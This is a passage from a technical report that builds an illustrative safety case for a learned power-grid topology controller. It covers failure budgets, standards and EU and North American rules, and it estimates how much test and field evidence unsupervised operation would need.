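The delay example shows how an operator could use such measurements, and why one measurement is not enough. Suppose a power station producing 1,000 MW disconnects and the frequency starts to fall at 0.2 hertz per second. The inertia M is then 1,000/0.2, or 5,000 MW per hertz per second. A controller with k = 20,000 MW per hertz has k/M = 4 per second, so with D = 0 a measured delay of 0.3 seconds is acceptable. On a windy night, with half as much inertia from rotating machines, k/M rises to 8 per second and the longest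 tolerable delay falls to 0.2 seconds, so the same controller with the same delay would be unstable. The operator would have to track inertia continuously, or choose a k low enough for the lowest inertia that can occur.

The assumption of constant voltage is harder to handle. Operators constantly measure voltages and know that they vary, but the theorem of Cui and colleagues gives no range of variation within which its conclusion still holds. Researchers would have to prove a version that allows for this variation.

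No measurement can confirm that a model is complete. In Spain, a proof about frequency control could have been correct, and based on accurate measurements of inertia and delay, even as rising voltage disconnected the power plants the controller relied on.

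## A worked safety argument for one topology controller

An operator that wants a controller to switch equipment without approval needs a safety case, which combines test results, proofs and measurements into one argument that outsiders can examine. The example below concerns an imaginary controller that opens and closes busbar couplers. Its safety case needs eleven supporting claims, most of them about the grid, the equipment and the control room rather than the learned policy. If the operator tolerates one dangerous state in ten years, at most about one in a million of the controller's decisions can be bad.

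### The parts of a safety case

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for a system's safety in a given application and environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that the developer must explain why the evidence is sufficient, so a list of completed tests or good practices is not a safety case.

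Suppose a region has nine busbar couplers, and a controller must never have more than three open at once. This small part of its safety case could look as follows:

- Claim: the controller cannot open a fourth coupler.
- Argument: a separate interlock blocks every opening command while three couplers are open.
- Evidence: engineers tested the interlock in all 504 cases (84 ways of having three couplers open, times the six closed couplers that a command could address).
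- Assumption: the interlock receives the true position of every coupler.
- Reason for doubt: a position sensor might stick and report an open coupler as closed.

Engineers call a reason for doubt a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting ones, which only weaken the support for it. A record of a fourth coupler opening would rebut the claim about the interlock. The stuck sensor undercuts it, because the claim may still be true but the 504 tests no longer show it.

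According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), developers must defeat or mitigate each defeater, or accept what remains of it as residual doubt. The paper's example is a claim that monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within a day. For illustration, it treats the remaining doubt as minor, assuming that monitoring might detect an attack late but would not miss it. In the coupler example, the operator could fit a second sensor of a different type. The residual doubt would then be that both sensors could be wrong at the same time.

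### The example controller and its top claim

No operator uses the controller described here, and its numbers are illustrative. It covers one 110 kV region with nine remotely operated couplers. Every five minutes, it may open or close one coupler or leave them all as they are. At most three may be open at once, which gives 130 permitted topologies. A learned policy proposes each action, and a safety filter simulates that action with AC power flow before the command goes out. People still handle redispatch, voltage control and maintenance.

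The top claim is that the controller, acting without prior human approval, causes on average no more than one dangerous state in ten years while the region is in the operating domain. A state is dangerous if the region breaks a limit, or would break one after a listed outage, for longer than the operator's rules allow. The controller causes such a state if it switches wrongly or fails to make a switch that would have prevented it. A continuous dangerous period counts once, however many decisions the controller makes during it.

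The operating domain might require all of the following:

- The state estimator has found a solution that agrees with the measurements to within a set tolerance.
- Demand and generation are within the ranges for which engineers have checked the permitted topologies.
- No more than two lines are out for maintenance.
- The frequency and the neighbouring grids are in their normal state.
- No storm is forecast that could cause several faults at once.

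Outside this domain, the controller hands control to the operators. A narrow domain makes the claims easier to support, but the operators must take over more often, and mostly in difficult conditions. If storms and maintenance put the region outside the domain for 30 per cent of the year, even a perfect safety case would cover only the other 70 per cent.

A limit on dangerous states is much stricter than the same limit on blackouts. Suppose ten listed outages occur each year at random times, and each would cause a blackout if it happened during a dangerous state. A limit of one blackout in ten years would then allow the region to be in a dangerous state 1 per cent of the time, about 88 hours a year. Control-room staff sometimes accept such states deliberately, as Koster observed at TenneT, so an operator would have to measure how often they do this before deciding whether one dangerous state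 in ten years is a reasonable target.

### Eleven claims

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard list is complete | Hazard analysis by control-room staff and protection engineers, compared with past disturbances | A disturbance whose cause could occur in the region but is not on the list |
| The input data are correct | Comparison with duplicate sensors and inspections on site | A wrong coupler position that passed every check |
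| Real loadings exceed predictions by at most 5 per cent | Predictions compared with measurements in all seasons and after many switching operations | One larger error inside the operating domain |
| The region is N-1 secure after each action | AC calculations for each permitted topology and listed outage, including busbar faults | A listed outage that breaks a limit after an approved action |
| A safe action is always available | A search or proof covering every permitted state and the outages that may follow | A permitted state from which every action is unsafe |
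| Switching is safe even when it fails | Breaker tests and simulations of late, failed and wrongly reported operations | A failed operation that leaves the region in a dangerous state |
| Protection and neighbours can cope with every permitted topology | A protection study for each topology and agreements with neighbours | A relay setting on either side of the border that differs from the study |
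| The controller detects when it is outside its domain | Replays of past records and of deliberately altered data | A state outside the domain that the monitor accepted |
| The fallback and human override work in time | Unannounced drills and tests on real equipment | A handover that takes longer than the grid can wait |
| Attackers cannot misuse the controller | Penetration tests by an outside team | An outsider who sends a command or alters the model unnoticed |
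| Changes do not invalidate the case | A complete record of changes, with checks repeated before each takes effect | A change to the grid or software that took effect before its review |

The claims about data, model error, N-1 security, safe actions and fallback restate for this controller the conditions a safety filter must meet before it can guarantee anything. The other claims cover ways the controller could cause harm even if the filter worked correctly.

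#### Completeness of the hazard list

Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete, but an operator can estimate how many hazards it is missing. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards and a second team, working separately, lists 30, including 24 that are also on the first list. The first team found 80 per cent of the second team's hazards. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are 40/0.8 = 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing.

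This estimate assumes that the teams overlook different things. If both were trained on power-flow studies, both may miss growing oscillations, and the estimate would be too low. The disturbances of 1996, 2006 and 2025 provide a check, since a complete list should include poor damping, a neighbour's lower relay setting, and power plants that disconnect at high voltage.

#### Switching operations that fail

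Suppose the controller switches four times a day, or 1,460 times a year, and the coupler fails to move in one of every 5,000 operations. An operation would then fail about once every three and a half years. That is well above the tolerated rate of dangerous states, so the filter may approve an action only if the region stays secure whether or not the coupler moves. Before acting again, the controller must also check whether the coupler moved.

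The example controller operates one breaker per action, so there are no intermediate states to check, which makes this claim easier to support.

Breakers also wear out. Manufacturers typically test high-voltage breakers for 2,000 or 10,000 cycles of closing and opening. A controller that opened or closed the same coupler every five minutes would complete 10,000 cycles in about ten weeks. The safety case therefore needs a limit on switching, which Grid2Op's cooldown of a few steps does not provide.

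#### Protection and neighbouring operators

Closing a coupler generally increases the short-circuit current, and opening one reduces it. If the current is too high, the breakers may be unable to interrupt it, and if it is too low, the relays may not recognise the fault. A power flow calculation shows neither problem. There are only 130 topologies, so protection engineers can study all of them in advance, at least for a fixed set of power stations and maintenance outages.

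Neighbouring grid operators need to know about switching that affects them. The EU's system operation guideline, Regulation (EU) 2017/1485, requires an operator to tell its neighbours "sufficiently in advance" about intended topology changes to equipment on their outage lists. A controller that decides every five minutes can hardly give such notice for each action. The operator could bar the controller from switching the couplers concerned, or agree with its neighbours beforehand on a set of topologies that they include in their own calculations.

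#### Fallback and human override

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes an approach by Bloomfield and Rushby in which simpler systems oversee and safeguard AI functions. For the couplers, the simpler system could be a program that holds the current topology, raises an alarm, and offers the operators a plan for returning to a topology they know well. A synchrocheck relay may block the return, because it stops a coupler from closing when the voltages on its two sides differ too much. The claim that a safe action always exists therefore has to account for these relays' checks.

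The handover also has to be fast enough. Suppose a line can carry an overload for 15 minutes after an outage. The controller may take up to five minutes to detect that it is outside its domain, the operators need eight minutes to understand the situation, and the switching takes three. The total can reach 16 minutes, so the claim fails, although each step seems reasonable on its own. Operators who rarely switch by hand may also become slower, so the drills have to continue for as long as the controller is in use.

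Operators must be able to control the breakers without relying on the controller's computer. Under the system operation guideline, a grid is in an emergency state if the means of controlling its breakers and couplers are unavailable for more than 30 minutes.

#### Attacks and changes

A failure rate describes attacks poorly, because an attacker who finds a weakness can wait for a heavily loaded day to use it. Ten years without an incident are therefore weak evidence about the eleventh. The operator has to limit the damage a successful attack could do, for instance with an interlock that software cannot change. An attacker could still choose the worst of the 130 topologies the interlock allows, so the operator also needs to know how much damage that topology could cause.

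A new line, a different relay setting or a retrained policy can invalidate evidence that was correct when engineers collected it. Some changes are outside the operator's control. For example, a software update to a solar park's inverters may change the voltage at which the park disconnects. The operator therefore needs agreements that require plant owners and neighbours to report such changes, and occasional tests to find unreported ones.

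### The failure budget

The controller makes 12 decisions an hour, or 12 × 24 × 365 = 105,120 a year and 1,051,200 in ten years. If each dangerous state begins with a single bad decision, one failure in ten years is about one per million decisions.

This figure includes decisions to leave the couplers alone. If the controller switches four times a day, it makes only 14,600 switches in ten years, and if all the dangerous states came from switching, one dangerous state per 14,600 switches would be acceptable. Both figures describe the same ten years, so someone who reads "one in a million" needs to know whether it counts all decisions or only switches.

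#### Adding up the ways to fail

The argument is that no dangerous state can occur while all eleven claims are true. Every dangerous state must then involve the failure of at least one claim. If F₁ to F₁₁ are the events in which each claim fails and leads to a dangerous state, then

P(F₁ or F₂ or … or F₁₁) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(F₁₁).

This bound holds whether or not the failures are related, because it counts an event twice if two claims fail at once. To keep the total at one in ten years, the operator can allow each claim one failure in 110 years, or about one in 11.6 million decisions. The operator can also set unequal shares, giving a small share to a claim with strong evidence and leaving more for the others.

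The sum is only as accurate as the probabilities in it. Attacks and hazards that the analysis missed have no measured probability. An operator can reserve part of the budget for them, but would have to set the size of that part by judgement.

#### Why shared causes prevent multiplication

A designer might hope to reach a very low failure rate by combining two moderately reliable checks. Suppose the policy proposes an unsafe action once in 100 decisions, and each of two checks misses one unsafe proposal in 1,000. If the checks fail independently, both miss the same proposal with a probability of

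0.001 × 0.001 = one in a million.

An unsafe action would then get through once in 100 million decisions, or about once in 950 years.

But both checks may use the same state estimate. If it shows an open coupler as closed, both may approve the same unsafe action. Reliability engineers describe this with a factor β, the share of each check's failures that comes from a cause common to both. With a miss probability p for each check, the probability that both miss is roughly

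βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the result of multiplying the two checks' failure probabilities. An unsafe action then gets through about once in nine and a half years, which uses up the whole budget. Reducing the checks' independent failures would barely help, because almost all of the risk comes from the first term. A sensor that measures the coupler's position separately would reduce the risk more than a third program that reads the same data.

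#### Confidence in the numbers

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one method that tries to express how much confidence a safety case deserves by counting the defeaters that engineers have identified and resolved. If engineers had identified eleven defeaters in the coupler case and resolved nine, its score would be 9|11. The score does not show whether the two open defeaters concern a minor delay or the main safety filter, and a team can raise it by adding defeaters that are easy to resolve.

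Calculated probabilities have a similar weakness. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice, because proponents usually support a technique with an illustrative example that gives a plausible answer. The failure budget still helps identify claims that would need unrealistically strong evidence, but a total below one failure in ten years does not prove that the controller is safe.

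### How published methods would treat the example

AMLAS divides the assurance of a learned component into six stages, covering its scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. It takes the safety requirements of the whole system as an input. For the coupler controller, it would therefore help with the learned policy and any learned part of the domain monitor, but the operator would have to work out most of the eleven claims separately. The policy still matters despite the filter, because a filter that only blocks proposals cannot prevent the dangerous state that can result when the policy never proposes a necessary switch.

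*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, using the example of a delivery vehicle that must reach a goal. It notes that the reward function complicates the order of the stages, because it belongs to the training stage but influences which states the program visits and therefore which data it learns from. In the coupler example, a reward that penalizes switching could leave the policy with little experience of the topologies it needs in an emergency. The paper leaves to future work how to produce evidence when a program is trained in simulation before real use, as any controller trained in Grid2Op is.

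UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products focused on vehicles, also relies on a safety case. According to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), the standard attaches safety performance indicators to parts of the case, so that measurements during operation can show when a claim no longer holds. For the claim about model error, the indicator could be the ratio of measured to predicted loading, which the operator can calculate for every line every five minutes. A ratio above 1.05 would contradict the claim even if nothing had gone wrong on the grid. The indicators would reveal little about a safe action that nobody has needed yet.

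IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software. It sets four safety integrity levels, and for functions in continuous use each level has a maximum rate of dangerous failures per hour:

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10⁻⁵ | More than 11 years |
| 2 | Below 10⁻⁶ | More than 114 years |
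| 3 | Below 10⁻⁷ | More than 1,140 years |
| 4 | Below 10⁻⁸ | More than 11,400 years |

One failure in ten years is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, so the example's target falls just short of the lowest level. The comparison is imperfect because relays and operators may still keep a dangerous state from becoming an accident. Even so, "one in a million decisions" is a less strict target than it sounds.

The standard also has a "proven in use" route, which lets a developer use experience from earlier applications as evidence about existing software. An operator might want to use it for a controller that has advised staff for years. A contributor to the System Safety Mailing List's *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* discussion calls the requirements weak. An advisory record would also be evidence about a different use, because staff rejected some of the suggestions and the record wouldn't show how the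 controller would have handled their consequences.

### Operating rules in Europe and North America

The EU guideline places its duties on the operator, and its articles on operational security don't specify whether a person or a program has to take each decision. Several of them set conditions for the coupler controller:

- The operator must analyse the listed outages at least every 15 minutes. The controller can take three decisions in that time, so it needs its own analysis for each action.
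- The grid need not meet the N-1 criterion during switching sequences or while the operator prepares and activates a remedy. The guideline sets no general time limit in minutes for these exceptions, so the safety case has to.
- When choosing a remedy, the operator must consider the risk of a failure or short circuit caused by changing the topology.
- The operator must assess dynamic stability at least once a year. If stability limits are reached before thermal or voltage limits, it must reassess them as soon as possible after a significant change to the grid.

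The last rule could be the hardest to meet. If a coupler switch counts as a significant change in a region where stability is the tighter limit, the controller would create work for stability engineers all day. Studying the 130 topologies in advance would help, as long as the studies also cover the power stations' varying output.

The guideline has stricter rules for special protection schemes, which act automatically. These schemes must be about as reliable as the primary protection of lines and transformers, and the operator must evaluate what would happen if they malfunctioned. A controller that makes routine changes every five minutes may not count as such a scheme, but it would be reasonable to hold it to the same tests.

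In North America, NERC's TOP-001 standard requires a real-time assessment of the grid at least every 30 minutes. PER-003 requires certified staff in real-time operating positions, so a controller could take over some decisions but not replace the control room. Under PRC-012, the reliability coordinator, which oversees a wider area, reviews each new remedial action scheme before it goes into service. These schemes detect predetermined conditions and respond automatically, for example by reconfiguring the grid. It is unclear whether this description fits a learned policy, because nobody has written down in advance which conditions lead to which action.

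### The EU AI Act

The AI Act treats AI systems used as safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data, document the design, keep automatic logs and give users adequate instructions. The system must allow effective human oversight and be accurate, robust and secure against attacks. The provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body, so an operator that built the coupler controller for its own use would also be the one assessing it.

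For human oversight, the Act requires that people be able to understand the system's limits, intervene, and stop it in a safe state. It does not require them to approve each action, so a controller that acts without prior approval can meet this requirement if the claim about fallback and override holds.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. It is unclear whether retraining a policy for a changed grid would count as a significant design change.

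The regulation counts any system whose failure would endanger health and safety as a safety component, but excludes systems used only to optimise performance or efficiency. Even if an operator introduced the coupler controller to save redispatch costs, the controller would probably be a safety component, because a wrong switch could cut off hospitals.

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which predate the regulation, are less clear. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, a system counts only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and the organisation using it has been designated a critical entity under EU law. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists anomaly detection in grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions on load distribution or stability, but excludes anomaly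 detection whose results a human operator checks, and the two are hard to tell apart.

None of the electricity examples in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) is a controller that switches by itself. The closest is a program that warns the control centre of an impending outage. The Commission excludes it partly because it does not act on its own and a false warning does not create an outage. Neither reason applies to the coupler controller. The guidelines also state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

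### The objection that safety cases invite confirmation bias

A team trying to show that its controller is safe may look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Suppose the team compares the model with 200 past disturbances and finds large errors in three. It investigates those three, discovers faulty meters, and excludes the three disturbances, so the remaining 197 support the claim. Each exclusion may be justified, but the team did not look for faulty meters in the other 197, where a measurement error might have hidden a bad prediction, so the record now looks better than it should.

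The best-known example of a flawed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave, which found that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". The paper adds that Nancy Leveson, the most prominent critic of safety cases, has identified similar problems, including confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that producing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

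Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, accept that the risk of confirmation bias deserves consideration. They reject some other criticisms, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They also note that the same questions apply to every safety activity. That is fair, but it only answers the suggestion that some other method has a better record.

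In the *NYTimes* (2014) thread on the System Safety Mailing List, Peter Ladkin asked why civil aviation assessors do not suffer badly from this bias if it is such a big problem. Another message on the list reports that companies present the same evidence to aviation authorities and in safety cases, with no visible systematic bias. These are experienced engineers' impressions, not measurements. Aviation authorities can also draw on decades of flights and accident investigations, but no comparable record exists for unsupervised topology control.

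As a remedy, *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes actively searching for defeaters and building counter-cases against the claims. Before collecting any evidence for the coupler controller, the operator could write down which findings would defeat the claims. Then, if the limit for model error is 5 per cent and the measured error is 7, the team cannot decide afterwards that 7 was acceptable. It could still argue that the meter was faulty, so it should check the meters for every disturbance before comparing any of the measurements with the model.

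The operator could also pay a second team to try to show that the controller is unsafe, and give that team the same data and access to the software. The second team would be biased too, but in the opposite direction. A regulator would then see the strongest evidence each side could find, which is especially important because the AI Act does not require an outside assessor.

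## How much field evidence unsupervised operation would need

An operator would need about 30 years without a dangerous state to show, from the operating record alone, that the coupler controller causes at most one in ten years. Earlier evidence from proofs, simulations and equipment tests can shorten the wait, but only to the extent that the models behind it are accurate. The operator can collect much of the record while people still approve every action. Published guidance supports moving to unsupervised operation in stages but does not specify how long a stage should last.

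### What a clean record supports

The calculation for certificates tested on random samples also applies to a controller's record. If the controller fails in each independent trial with probability p, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence after n clean trials that

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Malik's full system survived all 20 of its outage episodes, but its failure probability could still be as high as 14 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would have taken 299 episodes without a failure.

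The same reasoning applies to continuous operation. If dangerous states occur at random at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 per cent when λT is about 3. At a rate of one every ten years, that takes 30 years. Only time inside the operating domain counts, so a region that is outside it for 30 per cent of the year would need about 43 calendar years.

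One dangerous state during the trial raises the requirement to 47 years, and two raise it to 63. A controller that just meets the target has a 5 per cent chance of completing 30 years without a dangerous state, compared with about 75 per cent for one that is ten times safer. Many acceptable controllers would therefore fail the test, so it makes sense only for one that is probably much safer than the target.

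Testing in several regions at once can shorten the time needed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how the expected test time falls as more identical systems are tested. For software with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission, the expected wait for a single failure is over a million years with one system and 114 years with 10,000. The coupler controller's target of one failure in ten years is far easier to test. It is about 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability; their ultrareliable range starts below 10⁻⁷. Ten regions could collect 30 region-years in three years, provided they were alike and failed independently.

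### Why the bound can be too optimistic

Copies of a controller in neighbouring regions can fail at the same time, because they have the same flaws and face the same weather. Suppose the controller fails in every region during a certain kind of heatwave, which occurs in one year out of four, two and a half times the tolerated rate. Thirty years of operation in a single region would almost certainly expose the flaw. But ten regions operating for three years would have a 42 per cent chance (0.75³) of seeing no such heatwave, and would then have recorded 30 region-years without a failure.

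Counting decisions instead of years does not help, because decisions five minutes apart are made under almost the same grid conditions. Thirty years contain about 3.2 million decisions, but the 288 made on a quiet day are closer to one independent trial than to 288.

A short record also contains few of the events that matter most. If ten listed outages occur in a year and the controller handles them all, it may still mishandle up to 26 per cent of such outages. If it handles the only double fault that year, it may still mishandle up to 95 per cent of double faults, so the record provides almost no information about them.

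Strictly, the calculation also applies to only one version of the controller on one grid. An operator that retrains the policy every year has at most one year without a dangerous state for the current version, which supports an upper limit of three dangerous states a year. The operator could still use some of the older evidence by replaying past grid states and showing that the new version decides differently in only a few, which engineers can examine one by one. This works less well when the grid has changed.

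Repairs raise the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a bad repair can make software worse by any amount, and that only long operation without failure seems to give confidence that it has not. They also found that fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In tests of a command and control system, the total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so those that remain rarely cause failures and take longer to find.

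### What earlier evidence can add

The 30-year figure ignores everything the operator knew before the trial. A Bayesian calculation can include it. In Littlewood and Strigini's version, the chance of another t years without failure, after t₀ clean years, is

R(t) = ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a,

where a and b describe the observer's earlier belief about the failure rate. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 represents a kind of complete ignorance. In that case, any clean period has an even chance of being followed by another of the same length. After 30 clean years the chance that the next ten are also clean is 75 per cent, but after one clean year it is only 9 per cent.

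With a = 1, b acts as a number of clean years already completed. If earlier evidence counts as 20 years, the controller needs only ten more to reach the 30-year mark, but the operator has to justify the 20. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this is possible for very demanding targets. In one of their examples, someone who has tested for only a thousand hours and wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours essentially has to believe it beforehand.

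A good track record is not enough evidence either. If a development method has succeeded in all n previous uses, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the expected probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes in five controllers, that is 6/7, or about 86 per cent, even if the sixth project is just like the others.

In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stand by their main conclusion but would place more emphasis on confidence. They argue that good development practice and proofs are evidence that software may contain no relevant faults, rather than evidence for a particular failure rate.

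This distinction can make a trial of a few years worthwhile. Suppose engineers have studied all 130 topologies and are 80 per cent sure that the controller has no dangerous flaw. If a flaw would cause a dangerous state every two years on average, five years without one raise their confidence to 98 per cent. If it would cause one only every eight years, which is still too often, their confidence rises only to 88 per cent. A short trial is therefore good for ruling out flaws that would often cause dangerous states, but the earlier evidence has to rule out the rarer ones.

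#### Thirty simulated years in five weeks

Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. The coupler controller qualifies because it decides only every five minutes. A simulator that took one second per decision would cover 30 years of operation in about five weeks.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but that confidence in the results then depends on whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results are trustworthy. For a grid, the test equipment includes the entire grid model. If the judging program uses the same grid data as the safety filter, it will probably miss the filter's mistakes. Thirty simulated years without a failure would support a claim about the simulator, and the operator would still have to show that the claim applies to the real grid.

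According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 also recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### A staged programme

An operator can start with tests that cannot affect the grid and increase the controller's influence as evidence accumulates. The table gives measurements and stopping rules for the coupler controller. After a stop, engineers find the cause, correct it, and repeat every stage the correction affects.

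| Stage | What to measure | What should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded states | Share of states handled within five minutes; insecure proposals | A proposal that passes the filter but fails an independent security calculation |
| Independent simulators | Dangerous states per simulated year; differences between simulators | An unexplained difference, or an approved action followed by growing swings or a protection trip |
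| Hardware in the loop | Time from decision to breaker movement; response to lost or late signals | A failed command that leaves the simulated grid in a dangerous state |
| Shadow operation | Data faults; false and missed alarms; decisions that reviewers judge dangerous | An undetected wrong coupler position, or a dangerous decision |
| Operator-approved actions | Measured against predicted loading; reasons for each rejection | A loading more than 5 per cent above the prediction, or a dangerous proposal, even if staff rejected it |
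| Limited authority | Dangerous states; withdrawals; time staff need to take over | A dangerous state, or a withdrawal that fails |

#### Replay and independent simulators

Three years of archived data contain about 315,000 five-minute states of the operator's own region. Unlike Grid2Op's standard input, they include faulty measurements, unplanned work and switching by neighbours. Replaying them can show whether the controller handles real data and what it would have proposed on the most difficult days. But people were running the grid when the data were recorded, so once the controller chooses a different topology, the next recorded state no longer shows what would have followed. Engineers can calculate the resulting flows, but from then on they are testing in a simulation.

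The simulators for the next stage should come from a separate team with its own grid data, so that they do not share the filter's errors. At least one should be dynamic, meaning it calculates swings, voltage control and protection from moment to moment, since these broke up the western American grid in 1996 and the Iberian grid in 2025. Agreement between simulators still does not rule out a shared error, such as wrong settings that the owner of a solar park gave everyone.

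A small study illustrates why the test grid should differ from the training grid. Cubides-Herrera, Amaya and Duchon (2025), in *Towards Transferable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with high Post-Deployment Performance*, report that controllers trained in ideal simulators fail on real networks, for instance because the simulator neglects battery losses or sensor errors. During training, they penalize actions that lead to situations unlikely on the target grid. They also clean up the measurements. Their method saved up to 17.5 per cent of energy costs on a microgrid with one solar module, one load and one battery. This is encouraging for known kinds of mismatch, but a microgrid this small has none of the topology choices that make a transmission grid difficult to control.

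#### Stress tests and importance sampling

Engineers can use a simulator to combine high demand, outages and wrong measurements without waiting for them to coincide on a real grid, and search for combinations that make the controller fail. Each failure they find is useful, but a stress test does not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how often the invented conditions would occur. Littlewood and Strigini regard stress testing of software mainly as an aid to debugging.

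Importance sampling is a method for estimating how often a controller would fail. Engineers simulate rare conditions more often than they occur on the real grid, then give each result less weight to compensate. Suppose a dangerous combination of outage and high load occurs on one day in 10,000. Engineers make it occur on one simulated day in ten and give those days a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. In 1,000 simulated days, the combination occurs 100 times and the controller fails in five of them. The estimated failure probability is 5 × 0.001/1,000, or one day in 200,000, which is about once in 550 years. With ordinary sampling, engineers would have to simulate 200,000 days on average to see the first failure.

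The estimate depends on the figure of one day in 10,000. If storms tend to cause outages when the lines are heavily loaded, the combination might occur on one day in 500. The controller would then fail about once in 27 years, 20 times as often as estimated. If the simulator leaves out the overvoltage protection of power plants, the probability of a chain of disconnections like the one in Spain is zero in the model under any weighting.

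#### Hardware in the loop

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a computer simulates the grid in real time, sends signals to real equipment such as relays and substation controllers, and feeds the equipment's responses back into the simulation. Engineers can cut a communication link or delay a signal and see how the equipment reacts without risking a blackout. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine cyber and security agencies in seven countries, recommends such tests after simpler ones and before any trial on a live system.

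These tests can reveal wrong assumptions about delays, relay logic and failed commands, but not errors in the simulated part. A new breaker in a laboratory may also behave better than one that has stood outdoors for 30 years, and the tests run no faster than the real grid. To show that a coupler fails to move in fewer than one in 5,000 operations, engineers would need about 15,000 operations without a failure. Manufacturers test even their more durable breakers for only 10,000 cycles, so this evidence has to come from many breakers or from maintenance records.

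#### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the controller receives live data and decides every five minutes, but nobody carries out its decisions. This tests whether it stays available, recognises bad data and detects when it is outside its operating domain. False alarms matter especially because staff will soon stop taking alarms seriously if few of them are real. A monitor that wrongly raises an alarm at 1 per cent of decisions produces about 1,050 false alarms a year. If there are also 20 genuine faults, only about 2 per cent of the alarms are real.

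Shadow operation cannot show how the grid would have responded to the controller's own actions. Suppose the controller recommends opening a coupler at 18:00 and predicts that this will lower a line's loading from 0.95 to 0.80. The staff leave the coupler closed, and the loading stays at 0.95. This matches the prediction for a closed coupler, but nobody learns whether opening it would have given 0.80 or 1.05. At 18:05, the controller receives data from a grid with the coupler still closed, so it is not tested on the consequences of its first decision. Months of such data can contain thousands of the controller's decisions without showing how the grid responds when it carries out several in a row.

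Sometimes staff make the same switch that the controller proposed, and the operator can then compare the prediction with the result. Perhaps a tenth of the controller's 1,460 proposed switches a year would match. That would give 146 real tests, enough to bound the probability of a bad outcome at about 2 per cent per switch. This bound applies only to the kinds of switches that people also choose, which are probably the easier ones. The unusual topologies that make a search or a learned policy valuable would remain untested.

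#### Actions that operators approve

Operators can observe how the grid responds to a proposal only if someone carries it out. TenneT and Elia Group have built tools whose proposals people review before carrying them out, though neither company runs a learned policy. After each switch, the operator can compare the measured loadings with the predictions, including for topologies that staff would not have thought of.

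A dangerous proposal that staff reject does no harm to the grid, but the operator should record it as a controller failure. If reviewers find that one proposal in 200 was dangerous, the controller would have made about seven dangerous switches a year without supervision, roughly 70 times the tolerated rate. If they find none, each year of supervised operation adds to the evidence needed for unsupervised operation, at much less risk than letting the controller act alone.

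The two kinds of record are still not equivalent. Staff may approve a dangerous proposal without noticing, so a second team also has to review approved actions and moments when the controller should have acted but did not. Staff also prevent some problems before the controller has to deal with them. If they reject a poor switch at noon, nobody finds out whether the controller could have recovered from it by evening.

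#### Limited authority with automatic withdrawal

The first unsupervised actions should be ones that can do little damage. The operator might let the controller switch a single coupler, and only in hours when the region would stay secure after any listed outage, whether that coupler was open or closed. A separate program would withdraw the controller's access if a measured loading exceeded the predicted value by more than 5 per cent, a coupler failed to move, or data stopped arriving. The operator would add couplers and hours one at a time.

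This stage is the only one that tests the controller without people correcting it, but it provides little evidence about couplers and conditions not yet released. Even a first year with no dangerous states would support only an upper limit of three a year. Safety during this period therefore depends on restricting the harm a mistake can do, rather than on showing that mistakes are rare. Similarly, British nuclear guidelines cited by Littlewood and Strigini never allowed engineers to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so other safety mechanisms had to provide the remaining protection.

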